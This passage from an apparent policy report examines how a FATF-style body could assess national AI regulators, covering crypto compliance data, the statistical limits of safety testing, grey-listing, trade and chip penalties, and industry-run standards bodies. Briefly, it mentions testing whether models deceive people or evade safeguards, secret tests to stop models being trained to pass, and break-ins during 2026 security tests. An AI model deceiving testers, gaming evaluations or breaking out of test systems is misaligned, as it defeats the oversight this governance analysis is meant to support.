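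The standard could make adequate staffing a legal requirement, so that a country with an understaffed regulator would fail on paper as well as in practice. But a regulator could meet a quota of 15 testers by hiring 15 weak ones. A better check is to give the regulator a model with a hidden flaw and see whether its staff find it. Medical laboratories face similar checks when an outside body sends them samples whose contents it already knows. The assessors could use a model built for the purpose, so no developer would have to reveal its secrets. They could also measure the regulator's performance without waiting for a disaster. However, the exercise would test only the regulator's skill, and a skilled regulator could still be lenient with its own country's developer.

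A second country might have the opposite problem, with no AI law but an excellent institute that tests models by agreement with developers. It would do badly on technical compliance but well on effectiveness as long as developers cooperated, so assessors need both ratings.

### How long countries took to regulate crypto-assets

FATF has already extended its standard to a new and fast-changing technology. In October 2018 it brought crypto-assets, such as Bitcoin, under Recommendation 15, and in June 2019 added detailed rules. Countries must assess the risks, license or register crypto firms, supervise them and penalise those that break the rules. In its July 2026 update, FATF (2026) counted how many of the countries assessed so far had the necessary laws and powers.

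| Year | Countries assessed | Compliant or largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 12 (23%) | 33 | 8 |
| 2023 | 98 | 25 (26%) | 50 | 23 |
| 2024 | 130 | 33 (25%) | 65 | 32 |
| 2025 | 138 | 41 (30%) | 68 | 29 |
| 2026 | 149 | 52 (35%) | 64 | 33 |

Only one of the 52 countries in the latest count was fully compliant. These figures are compatible with Wagman's point that more than 120 countries have adopted the crypto framework, because a country can adopt a framework and still leave large gaps. The yearly percentages measure progress imperfectly, since each year's total includes newly assessed countries. Still, more than seven years after the change, about two thirds of the assessed countries had at least moderate shortcomings in their laws. FATF notes that countries with fewer resources struggle most, but Belgium, a rich country, was rated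 non-compliant in December 2025.

Countries are further behind in applying the rules than in passing them. In FATF's 2026 survey, 95 of 130 countries said they required crypto firms to be licensed or registered, but only 76 had licensed or registered one. Of the countries with laws requiring crypto firms to pass on information about who is sending and receiving money, almost half had not yet taken any action to enforce them.

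The survey also shows why outside assessors are useful. Of the 145 countries that answered the question, 124 said they had assessed the risks of crypto-assets. But assessors found that only 48 of the 149 countries they examined met or mostly met the requirement on risk. The figures are not directly comparable, because the requirement also covers what a country does about the risks and some of the assessments are older than the survey, but the gap is still too wide to rely on self-reporting alone.

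Some governments have banned crypto firms instead of supervising them. Thirty-three countries had a full or partial ban in 2026, twice as many as in 2023, and assessors had rated only six of them largely compliant. A ban is easy to pass, but the government still has to find the firms that ignore it. Governments might be tempted to do the same with AI. A country without a frontier developer could ban the training of dangerous models and never check what foreign customers were doing in its data centres.

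An AI standard could succeed with far fewer countries at first, because only a few have frontier developers. If those few complied, delays in a hundred others would matter less. But the crypto record is a serious warning for checks on customers for computing power, because evaders can escape these checks by moving to any country with large data centres and weak rules.

### What tests can and cannot show

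FATF's assessors can read a law and count convictions. Assessors of AI regulation would have to judge whether a regulator had tested models properly, and experts disagree about how to do that. In 2023, Trager and colleagues described testing models for dangerous capabilities as an emerging field and noted that a model's abilities can be hard to predict. Those abilities can also change after release, for example when someone connects the model to new tools.

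A test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that the model is safe. Suppose that testers send a model *n* dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the true chance of a harmful answer is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can be 95% confident only that *p* is below the value that makes this equal to 5%, which is roughly:

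*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, if criminals sent it a million such requests a year, it might answer 1,000 of them. The real risk is higher, because the calculation assumes that criminals' requests resemble the testers', and criminals look for wordings that the testers missed. A regulator could do everything right and still approve a dangerous model, so assessors should not treat every accident as proof of bad regulation.

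Testers also get better results with more access, which again raises the problem of secrecy. At a minimum, they send the model questions and read its answers, but with more access they can examine its internal workings or how the developer trained it. FATF makes its assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the country they visit must guard against listening devices. Such promises are harder to trust when the files describe a training method that rival developers want than when they concern a casino's customer checks.

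Trager and colleagues suggest copying the way the IAEA handles material from national intelligence services, which they expect to help but not to solve the problem. At the IAEA, a few trusted staff see the material, sometimes in private briefings with the agency's head, and anyone who leaks it is punished. In some cases, assessors would not need the secret information. For example, they could estimate how efficient a developer's methods have become, without seeing them, by comparing the computing power it used with its model's test results.

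Finally, AI models change much faster than FATF reviews countries. If a developer released a new leading model every four months, it would release 18 in one six-year cycle. Austria's report was published almost ten months after the assessors' visit ended, long enough for a model examined during such a visit to go out of date. This is a good reason to assess regulators instead of models. A regulator that tested one model well will probably test the next one well, unless its methods stop working or developers hire away its best staff. Both could easily happen within six years.

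### Checks between reviews

Each country's regulator could report to the international body every few months on its staff numbers, the models it had tested, the methods it had used and any incidents. ICAO can already require a country to answer questions about its safety oversight. FATF's crypto surveys show that self-reporting can reveal trends, but also that countries describe themselves too favourably. An AI body should therefore use the reports mainly to decide where to send assessors next.

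National AI safety institutes could also test the same model separately and compare their results. If one institute found that a model could help build a weapon and the other did not, assessors would learn about the second institute's testing as well as about the model. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has its testing bodies review one another but forbids countries to repeat each other's tests, since a country could use repeat testing to keep out foreign goods. For AI, some repetition is justified while the tests are still unreliable. Persuading a government to let a foreign institute examine its leading developer's model would be harder. Trager and colleagues expect allies to share information more readily, so joint testing would probably begin among countries that already trust one another.

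Governments could also agree to hold an immediate review after a serious incident. When something goes wrong, aviation authorities act without waiting for the next audit. In 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el Sheikh, Britain stopped all its flights to and from the airport. Under a similar rule for AI, assessors would have gone to the United States and Britain after the break-ins during security tests in 2026. They could have asked when the authorities learned of each break-in and whether anyone checked that the test systems were cut off from the internet.

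Such a rule could encourage governments to hide incidents to avoid a review. The body could reduce this temptation by limiting the review to the incident itself if the government reported it promptly, and reopening all of the country's ratings if it did not. Near misses should also lead to reviews, because the first serious incident could be irreversible, and a review afterwards would come too late.

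## How non-compliance would be made costly

A government can ignore a bad evaluation that has no consequences. FATF creates consequences by putting countries with poor results on its grey and black lists, after which banks and other governments decide how to treat them. The proposals for AI rely on other kinds of pressure, in which a country that failed its review could lose customers for its AI products, supplies of advanced chips or access to the best foreign models.

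### How a country gets onto a list

Listing usually starts with the ratings. The October 2024 version of FATF's procedures, which FATF has since amended, sends a country to a special review group if its evaluation meets any one of four conditions:

- It is only partially compliant or non-compliant with at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has such a rating on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer due diligence, record-keeping and suspicious transactions.
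- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 Immediate Outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
- Its effectiveness is low on at least six of the 11.

Austria had eight moderate ratings and no low ones in 2026, so it qualifies for closer monitoring but not for this review. Any member can nominate a country for review, for example because it has weakened its laws since its evaluation or keeps failing to help foreign investigators. A country also faces review if it stays out of the system or won't let FATF publish its evaluation promptly.

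Among the countries that qualify, FATF gives priority to its members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). It doesn't pursue countries that the United Nations classes as least developed unless members agree that one poses a significant risk.

A country under active review normally gets a year to fix its problems before FATF names it publicly. According to FATF (2025), if the country makes too little progress, officials from FATF and the country's regional body draft an action plan with the government, which then makes a high-level political commitment to complete the plan by set dates. The country then joins the grey list and reports on its progress at regular meetings with the same officials.

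The black list is for governments that refuse to make this commitment or don't keep it. About a year after the commitment, if most of the actions are overdue, FATF can find the country's progress insufficient and ask its members to make their banks apply extra checks to business with that country. If that fails, FATF can call for countermeasures, such as forbidding banks to open branches there. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that three countries were on the black list at the end of October. FATF called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only extra checks for Myanmar.

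To get off the grey list, a country must complete its plan. A team of at least five officials then visits, normally for two days, to check that the reforms are in force and that a minister still supports them. The plenary decides on removal by consensus. On 30 October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. At the same meeting it warned Vietnam for reforming too slowly, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026). Vietnam had been on the grey list since June 2023, so the pressure doesn't always work quickly.

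Speed matters more for AI than for money laundering. Under FATF's timetable, at least a year passes between a bad evaluation and the grey list, and about another year before the black list. In that time, a developer could release several new models. An AI body could keep the slow procedure for weak laws, but it would need a much faster one for a government knowingly allowing a dangerous release.

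### From the list to the economy

Grey-listing places no formal restrictions on transactions, but banks may still react because they face more scrutiny from regulators and because the country might later move to the black list (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). The US Treasury's financial crime unit tells American financial firms to consider FATF's position on listed countries when they review their procedures. The European Union goes further and usually adds grey-listed countries to its own high-risk list, and EU banks must then apply extra checks.

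Suppose a bank in New York makes $60,000 a year by holding an account for a bank in a small country. After the country is grey-listed, the New York bank spends another $80,000 a year reading documents and questioning payments. The account now loses money, so the bank raises its fees or closes the account, even if it suspects nobody of a crime. It would keep an account that brought in $2 million a year despite the same extra cost. The pressure therefore falls hardest on countries whose business is worth least to foreign banks.

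South Africa, which was on the grey list from 2023 to 2025, is a much larger market, but investors there expected some of the same effects. Sandy McGregor, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Allan Gray, told clients that the listing did not ban business with the country but would hold back foreign capital and raise compliance costs, because compliance departments work by ticking boxes (reported by Moonstone, a South African financial news service). A bank that works this way treats firms in a listed country much the same, however well run they are.

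The best-known estimate of how much countries lose from grey-listing comes from the IMF. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that grey-listing cut capital inflows to emerging and developing economies by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Listed countries differ from others in ways that also put off investors, such as weak courts or unstable governments, so the effect of listing is hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold addressed this with a machine-learning method that selects, from a long list of country characteristics, the ones that matter most for the comparison. They then estimated the effect of listing with those characteristics held constant. The method can only adjust for what is in the data. If a corruption scandal both frightened investors and helped to put a country on the list, the estimated effect of listing could include losses that the scandal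 caused.

Other studies have found smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments between banks but sent as many as before, with little evidence of harm to trade. The political economist Robert Kudrle studied how blacklisting by various international bodies affected the assets and liabilities of banks in tax havens. The results varied by haven, list and type of asset, with no important effect overall.

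These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kudrle studied places that attracted some of their customers through secrecy, and those customers may not have minded a blacklisting. Collin and colleagues counted payments, whereas the IMF study measured the value of investment, which a few large investors can change. Timing also matters because, as Lagarda and Verastegui warn, firms may react while an evaluation is still going on. If inflows fall from 100 to 94 before the listing and to 92 after it, a study that compares only the months around the listing will find a loss of two instead of eight. Grey-listing probably often hurts the listed country, but the estimate of 7.6% of GDP is too uncertain to use in designing penalties for AI.

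### Market pressure or peer learning

Governments may change their laws because they fear these losses, whatever their true size. The political scientist Julia Morse makes the strongest case for this explanation in her article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and her later book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. She argues that banks treat FATF's lists as credible information about risk. International banks moved resources away from listed countries, which made it more costly for governments to do nothing. Morse finds that the listing process significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing.

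A rival explanation is that peer learning deserves more of the credit. Officials from different countries examine one another's systems, argue about what works and revise the standard based on experience. For about its first decade, FATF monitored its members without a formal enforcement policy, and some early delegates explicitly rejected blacklists. The members first improvised penalties in the 1990s, when Turkey had not made money laundering a crime and Austrian banks still offered anonymous accounts.

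FATF's harshest period also ended badly. In 2000 it began listing non-members it considered uncooperative, and within two years it had named more than 20. The IMF and the World Bank refused to work with FATF on evaluations while the listing continued. FATF stopped adding names after 2002 and had cleared the list by 2006. The current grey list is milder, because a country mainly has to show that it is cooperating and making progress.

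Peer review can also change the reviewers' minds. Mexican and American delegates have described persuading their peers that an unusual domestic law came closer to the standard than the assessors had thought. Some of the fear of how markets will react to listing may rest on reputation alone. A German treasury official told an interviewer that countries feared listing would hurt their image and credit ratings, but when asked for an example, replied, "It's simply believed."

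A finance minister who believes a listing would be disastrous will try to avoid it, so the belief alone is enough to encourage compliance for a while. That belief would probably fade if FATF never carried out its threats, but in 2022 it moved Myanmar from the grey list to the black list. Morse's evidence also fits the timing of new laws better than peer learning alone does. Peer learning more convincingly explains the quality of those laws and the changes that no deadline required.

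An inexperienced AI regulator that wants to test models properly can learn how from foreign colleagues, and threatening its government would add little. Penalties are for a government that understands the risk but chooses to protect its national developer, since it has nothing to learn from those colleagues. FATF's record is least helpful in that case. Most countries that fall short of its standards are never blacklisted, although Tom Wheeler's Brookings commentary says that failing to comply meant blacklisting in the financial markets. FATF has never put a G7 country on its blacklist or its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership but has not blacklisted the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

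### New laws and less crime

Even where the pressure works, it may produce laws that have little effect on crime. In 2022, FATF put technical compliance at 76% but effectiveness at only 21%, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, found a wide gap between rich and poor countries. In the previous round of evaluations, 43% of FATF members achieved high or substantial effectiveness, compared with 14% of the countries that belong only to its regional counterparts.

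Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, thinks the whole policy has failed. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), he estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost firms more than a hundred times as much as governments recover from criminals. On this view, FATF has succeeded in spreading a standard that does not work.

Pol's estimate depends on very rough guesses about criminals' income, and it leaves out deterrence. If bank checks force a drug dealer to pay a launderer 20% instead of 5%, crime becomes less profitable even if the police recover nothing. Checks may also prevent some crimes altogether, which would never appear in figures for confiscated money. However, nobody has measured these benefits well enough to show that they justify the cost.

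An AI regime could end up with a regulator in every country and thousands of safety reports, but no sign that serious misuse had become rarer. It should therefore base penalties on things that are hard to fake, such as whether a regulator's staff can find a flaw that assessors have planted in a model. It should not judge countries by the number of new laws they pass, because passing laws is the easiest part of the job.

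### Charities and poor countries

Financial crime rules have often hurt people who had little to do with the crimes. Charities are the clearest case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF adopted a recommendation on protecting charities from abuse by terrorists. Some governments used it to justify restrictions on organisations they disliked, and many banks came to see any charity that worked in a war zone as a bad risk. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, found that two thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banking, such as closed accounts and delayed transfers, which can leave a clinic without fuel.

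FATF has rewritten its guidance to discourage this, but slowly. The UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes in December 2022, but FATF added the exemption to its Recommendation 6, on terrorist sanctions, only in June 2026. The consultancy Plenitude's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026) advised firms to make sure their controls allowed for such aid. The same plenary added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list.

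Poor countries can lose their links to the world's banking system. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020), a study by the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of foreign banks providing such links fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. FATF was only one cause, since banks also cut unprofitable business after the financial crisis. With less competition, families who depend on money from relatives abroad face higher fees, and some people switch to informal channels that are harder for the police to monitor.

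In February 2025, more than half of the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). A small finance ministry may have only a handful of specialists, and AML Intelligence notes that the people who must write progress reports are often the ones who should be carrying out the reforms. The reviews can therefore delay the reforms they are meant to encourage.

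This is why FATF now passes over most of the least developed countries. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of countries with few resources on its lists during the new round of evaluations. At the same time, it became stricter with its own members. Elisa de Anda, FATF's president until June 2026, told AML Intelligence that a member whose ratings met the conditions would enter the process automatically, which she called "holding ourselves accountable".

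An AI body could begin with the approach FATF eventually reached, and review only countries with a frontier developer or very large data centres. Companies might respond by building data centres in countries just below the threshold, so members should be able to nominate a country for review, as they can in FATF. The penalties also need exceptions from the start. A ban on selling AI services to an uncertified country could cut off a hospital that uses a foreign model to translate for its patients, without affecting the developer that caused the problem.

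### Bans on imports and limits on chips

Trager and colleagues would enforce their proposed certificates through import and export restrictions. Participating countries would allow the import or sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They would also refuse to export advanced chips, and perhaps models, to countries without a certificate.

Suppose a French company sells software for reading medical scans, built on a model from a country that has just lost its certificate. The company could no longer sell the software in participating countries, so it would probably switch to another model, and the original model's developer would lose a customer. French firms would avoid models from uncertified countries roughly as banks avoid business with countries on FATF's lists, except that the law would require the firms to do so.

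The ban would be easiest to enforce on products that contain a model and already need official approval, such as medical devices or cars. A regulator could make the manufacturer declare which model it uses. A ban on anything made with the help of uncertified AI would be close to impossible to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell which model wrote a piece of code or helped to design a toy, and software crosses borders without passing through customs. Trager and colleagues describe how auditors trace sustainable timber from the forest to the shop, but a model, unlike timber, can be copied. If a developer has published its model's weights, a firm could use the model privately, leaving auditors no supplier to trace.

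Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so limits on exporting them are easier to police. Trager and colleagues draw on the example of the groups of countries that coordinate export controls on missile parts and on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Members of such a group tell one another which sales they have refused and agree not to make those sales themselves, so that a buyer turned away by one country doesn't simply go to another.

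Export limits, however, work slowly. A country that owned a million advanced chips and planned to double its stock every year could still use all of them the day after exports stopped completely. After two years, it would have one million chips instead of the planned four million. This would be a serious loss for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but it wouldn't stop a model that is already in training. Smuggling and domestic production would reduce the loss.

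Governments also have to keep the penalty in place when their own companies complain. Punishing another country usually hurts the punisher too, so each government hopes that others will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept buying AI from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so enforcing the penalty would be easier than waiving it. They admit that the arrangement could break down. If the United States or the European Union left, the other members would have to drop the rule or lose one of their largest markets, and they would probably drop the rule.

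A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, cited in support of penalties for non-compliance, found that international treaties mostly fail to achieve their aims but do better when they contain trade or finance provisions. This is encouraging, though governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. Nobody has tested such penalties on a technology the participants are racing to develop.

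The restrictions would also need to survive a challenge under international trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit members from discriminating against one another's products, with exceptions for protecting human life and essential security interests. A certificate that any country could earn by meeting the same test would be easier to defend than one used as an excuse to keep out competitors.

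The politics of chip exports create a more basic problem. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary but probably not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because governments already restrict these exports for other reasons. If the United States refused to sell China its best chips regardless of what China did about safety, threatening to cut off those chips would give China no reason to comply.

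### Access to models as a reward

In the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed enforcing AI standards by rewarding compliance. He called for a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). His models included international financial standards, aviation safety and the IAEA. The forum would include government representatives and independent experts, and Altman hoped it would also restrain the leading companies.

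Offering access has some advantages over a ban. A country gains something visible by joining, and a government can more easily defend a safety law at home if the law brings the country's hospitals and companies better AI. Developers can switch off access within hours, whereas limits on chips take years to hurt. Access can also vary by degree, so a country with a weak regulator might get the ordinary models but not the versions that are best at finding software flaws.

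Events a few weeks earlier had shown that access was a source of leverage. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic briefly withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It restored Fable 5 around the time Altman's article appeared. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners.

The same events made the offer less credible. The order applied to foreigners in general, including those in countries that had done nothing wrong. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that the order increased fears of tight American control over the technology. At the G7 summit that month, Altman said that OpenAI recognised the sovereignty of the democracies present but was an American company under American law. A government could therefore follow every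 rule of the forum and still lose access because of a decision in Washington. To make the offer credible, the United States would have to limit its freedom to cut off members that complied, perhaps by agreeing to give notice and reasons.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the plan. A forum that distributed American models would bring the company customers, and countries that came to rely on those models might spend less on developing their own. The plan carries a safety risk too, because it would reward good regulation with wider access to powerful models. That makes sense only if the forum checks who can use the models in the countries that receive them.

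The offer's main weakness, which Shankar's idea of withholding access shares, is that it matters much less to a country with its own frontier developers than to one without them.

### When compliance pays

A simple calculation makes the difference clear. Let *C* be what it costs a country to comply, *p* the probability that it suffers a penalty if it doesn't, and *L* the loss that the penalty would cause. A government that cares only about these costs will comply if:

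*C* < *p* × *L*

The probability of a penalty depends mainly on whether assessors discover the failure and whether the members then agree on a penalty and apply it. The figures below are invented, and all the sums are for one year.

| | Small importer of AI | Country with frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of complying (*C*)** | $20 million | $30 billion |
| **Chance that assessors discover a failure** | 50% | 50% |
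| **Chance that members then act** | 80% | 40% |
| **Probability of a penalty (*p*)** | 40% | 20% |
| **Loss from the penalty (*L*)** | $1 billion | $60 billion |
| **Expected penalty (*p* × *L*)** | $400 million | $12 billion |
| **Does compliance pay?** | Yes | No |

The small importer has to pay for a regulator and for customer checks at a few data centres. If it refuses, it may lose access to the foreign models that its companies use every day. Complying would be in its interest even if the probability of a penalty were only a little above 2%, so a fairly weak regime could influence such a country.

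Complying costs the country with frontier developers so much because it has to delay some releases and may lose customers to rivals abroad. A penalty would reduce its exports and its supply of foreign chips, but its companies could still use their own models at home. Other governments would also hesitate to punish it, because their own businesses might depend on its AI. Compliance would pay only if the probability of a penalty rose above 50%, the resulting loss rose above $150 billion, or the cost of complying fell below $12 billion.

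The last of these may be the most realistic. Much of the cost of compliance comes from the fear that rivals will use the delay to get ahead. If rivals accepted the same limits and everyone could check that they kept to them, the cost might fall from $30 billion to $10 billion. Compliance would then be worthwhile without any increase in the penalty. A government might also value the lower risk of a disaster at home, which the formula leaves out. If it put that benefit at $20 billion a year, the net cost would again be $10 billion. But the governments that expect little benefit from safety rules are also the ones that most need pressure to comply.

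A government could also comply only on paper. Suppose the country with frontier developers could pass an impressive law and set up a feeble regulator for $1 billion, and that this cut the chance of discovery from 50% to 10%. The probability of a penalty would fall to 4%, and the expected penalty to $2.4 billion. Pretending to comply would then cost $3.4 billion in total, compared with $12 billion for open defiance and $30 billion for real compliance, so it would be the cheapest choice. The small importer would have less reason to pretend. Even if a sham regulator cost it only $2 million and lowered the chance of discovery by the same amount, its expected penalty would be $80 million, four times the cost of real compliance.

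Heavier penalties are a poor way to deter the larger country from complying only on paper. If assessors caught only one in ten sham regulators, the penalty would have to exceed $725 billion a year to make honest compliance cheaper. Better assessors who caught nine in ten would reduce the required penalty to about $81 billion.

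## Who would run the body and pay for it

Skilled assessors would do more than heavy penalties to stop governments from complying only on paper, but somebody has to employ them and get them access to companies' closely guarded models. FATF manages with a small staff because governments lend it most of the experts it needs, but few governments have AI experts to lend. The companies that employ most of those experts have offered to set up and pay for a standards body, but it would depend on the companies it checks.

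### How FATF runs on borrowed staff

The G7 created FATF with a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify anything. An AI body could start the same way, with a joint declaration by a few governments.

FATF's members decide by consensus, negotiating until nobody objects strongly enough to block a decision. LawAI reports a common criticism that consensus among many states is slow and produces only the weakest rule everyone can accept. It also reviews a plan by the researcher Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez that would let a supermajority decide. In a body of 40 members that needed three quarters of them to agree, it would take 11 governments to block a decision, whereas under consensus one might be enough. But a body without legal force gains little by outvoting a government, which can leave its own law unchanged. Consensus therefore suits the main duties in an AI standard, while voting suits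 the details of tests, which need frequent changes.

FATF's secretariat works from the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It organises meetings and supports the assessors, most of whom remain employees of their own governments. FATF's members fund the secretariat through annual contributions. Banks neither fund FATF nor vote in it, but they can present their views at events such as its Private Sector Collaborative Forum, where Malhotra spoke in March 2025.

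FATF has no outside court of appeal. A country that dislikes its rating can argue with the assessors and then with the other governments in the plenary. Countries can tolerate this because the rating has no direct legal effect. But a company that can't release a model might lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and would want a hearing before someone who took no part in the decision. Gutierrez's plan includes an arbitration board for complaints from developers as well as from states.

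FATF's methods fit AI badly in two respects. Its assessors mostly need laws, case files and statistics, which a government can hand over, but AI assessors would need access to models that belong to companies. FATF can also borrow a bank supervisor from a finance ministry for a few weeks, but hardly any government has people to lend who can test a frontier model.

### Hassabis's standards body

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, is a non-profit funded by fees from its industry members, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Much of its expertise also comes from the industry. Besides making rules for brokers, it monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses staff and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

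Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) proposes that the United States set up a similar body for AI. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for scarce specialists and a lot of computing power.

The body would choose benchmarks and set the scores above which a model counts as "frontier". It would encourage any organisation with such a model to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on security and safety research. Developers would share each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. National laboratories would help with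 national security tests. The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

The words "up to" weaken the proposal, because a developer that handed over its model two days before release would arguably comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. Even 30 days is too short for the longer laboratory studies of biological risk.

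Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. The law creating the body could provide one by making the tests compulsory after a year unless the supervising agency published its reasons for a delay. Such a law would probably be necessary. Kahn notes that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, and its authority concerns securities, not AI models.

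Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within months (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft White House order had meanwhile failed to win enough support inside the administration. By 24 September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Industry would fund their Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as it funds FINRA, with no equivalent of the SEC to oversee it. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had explained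 how it would enforce them.

### An international agency

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, want a public body with a much wider membership. Their *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both had served on the UN's advisory body on AI, and they objected that Sam Altman's proposed forum left the UN out.

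The agency would maintain shared evidence about AI and support common standards for testing, incident reports and monitoring. It would also help governments build up their regulators and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. An earlier version of Chesterman's idea, which LawAI describes, was closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under that version, the agency would have traced the people responsible for "rogue" AI systems and enforced, in stages, a ban on uncontrollable ones. The newer plan lists no enforcement powers, which makes it easier for governments to accept but leaves open what happens when a country ignores the standards.

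Chesterman and Hall propose that willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" begin the work without waiting for a universal treaty. Others could join later. The work would build on the existing international network of government AI institutes, which is already developing shared measurement methods.

| | FATF-style body | Hassabis's standards body | Chesterman and Hall's agency |
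|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding act** | Declaration by a few governments | American decision or law | Agreement among willing states |
| **Members** | Governments | Frontier developers | States, with scientists, civil society and companies taking part |
| **Who decides** | Governments, by consensus | A board with independent experts | Not specified |
| **Staff** | Small secretariat and borrowed assessors | Large technical staff | Scientists, building on existing institutes |
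| **Access to models** | Through national regulators | Directly from developers | Not specified |
| **Funding** | Governments | Mostly industry | Not specified |
| **Appeals** | To the other members | Not specified | Not specified |

### Which jobs belong together

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight jobs that international bodies might do for AI. Four concern the technology: safety research, building agreement about risks, developing frontier AI and giving countries access to it. The rest concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

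Ho and colleagues would let one organisation set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. FATF does all three, and each job makes the others easier. If assessors find that five countries have misread the same rule, the rule probably needs rewriting. A country that fails a review needs advice, and its reviewers already know what is wrong.

Research and building scientific agreement also belong together, but in a separate organisation. Ho and colleagues want a buffer between the experts who assess risks and the policymakers who act on national interests. If a scientific panel's warning could lead directly to trade penalties, governments would fight over who sat on the panel. Climate scientists can resist some of this pressure because they have so much evidence. A recent climate assessment drew on 14,000 papers, while Ho and colleagues found relatively little research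 on the risks of advanced AI.

Distributing AI is the job that conflicts most with checking countries. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that access to safe models could reward countries for accepting the rules. But a body that supplied models would have a reason to find them safe and to be lenient with the governments waiting for them. It would do better to publish its ratings and leave the supply of models to another organization.

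### Industry money and industry influence

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy put independence first among five questions that an AI version of FINRA has to settle (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations commentary). The others are national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

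FINRA's record gives reason for concern. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. One year is a short time in which to judge a new power. Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss because he oversaw the fines himself.

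An industry-funded AI body would depend more on each member's money than FINRA does, because FINRA has thousands of members. If six developers shared the cost equally, the first to leave would take a sixth of the budget with it. As long as membership was voluntary, a developer could leave after a single bad result.

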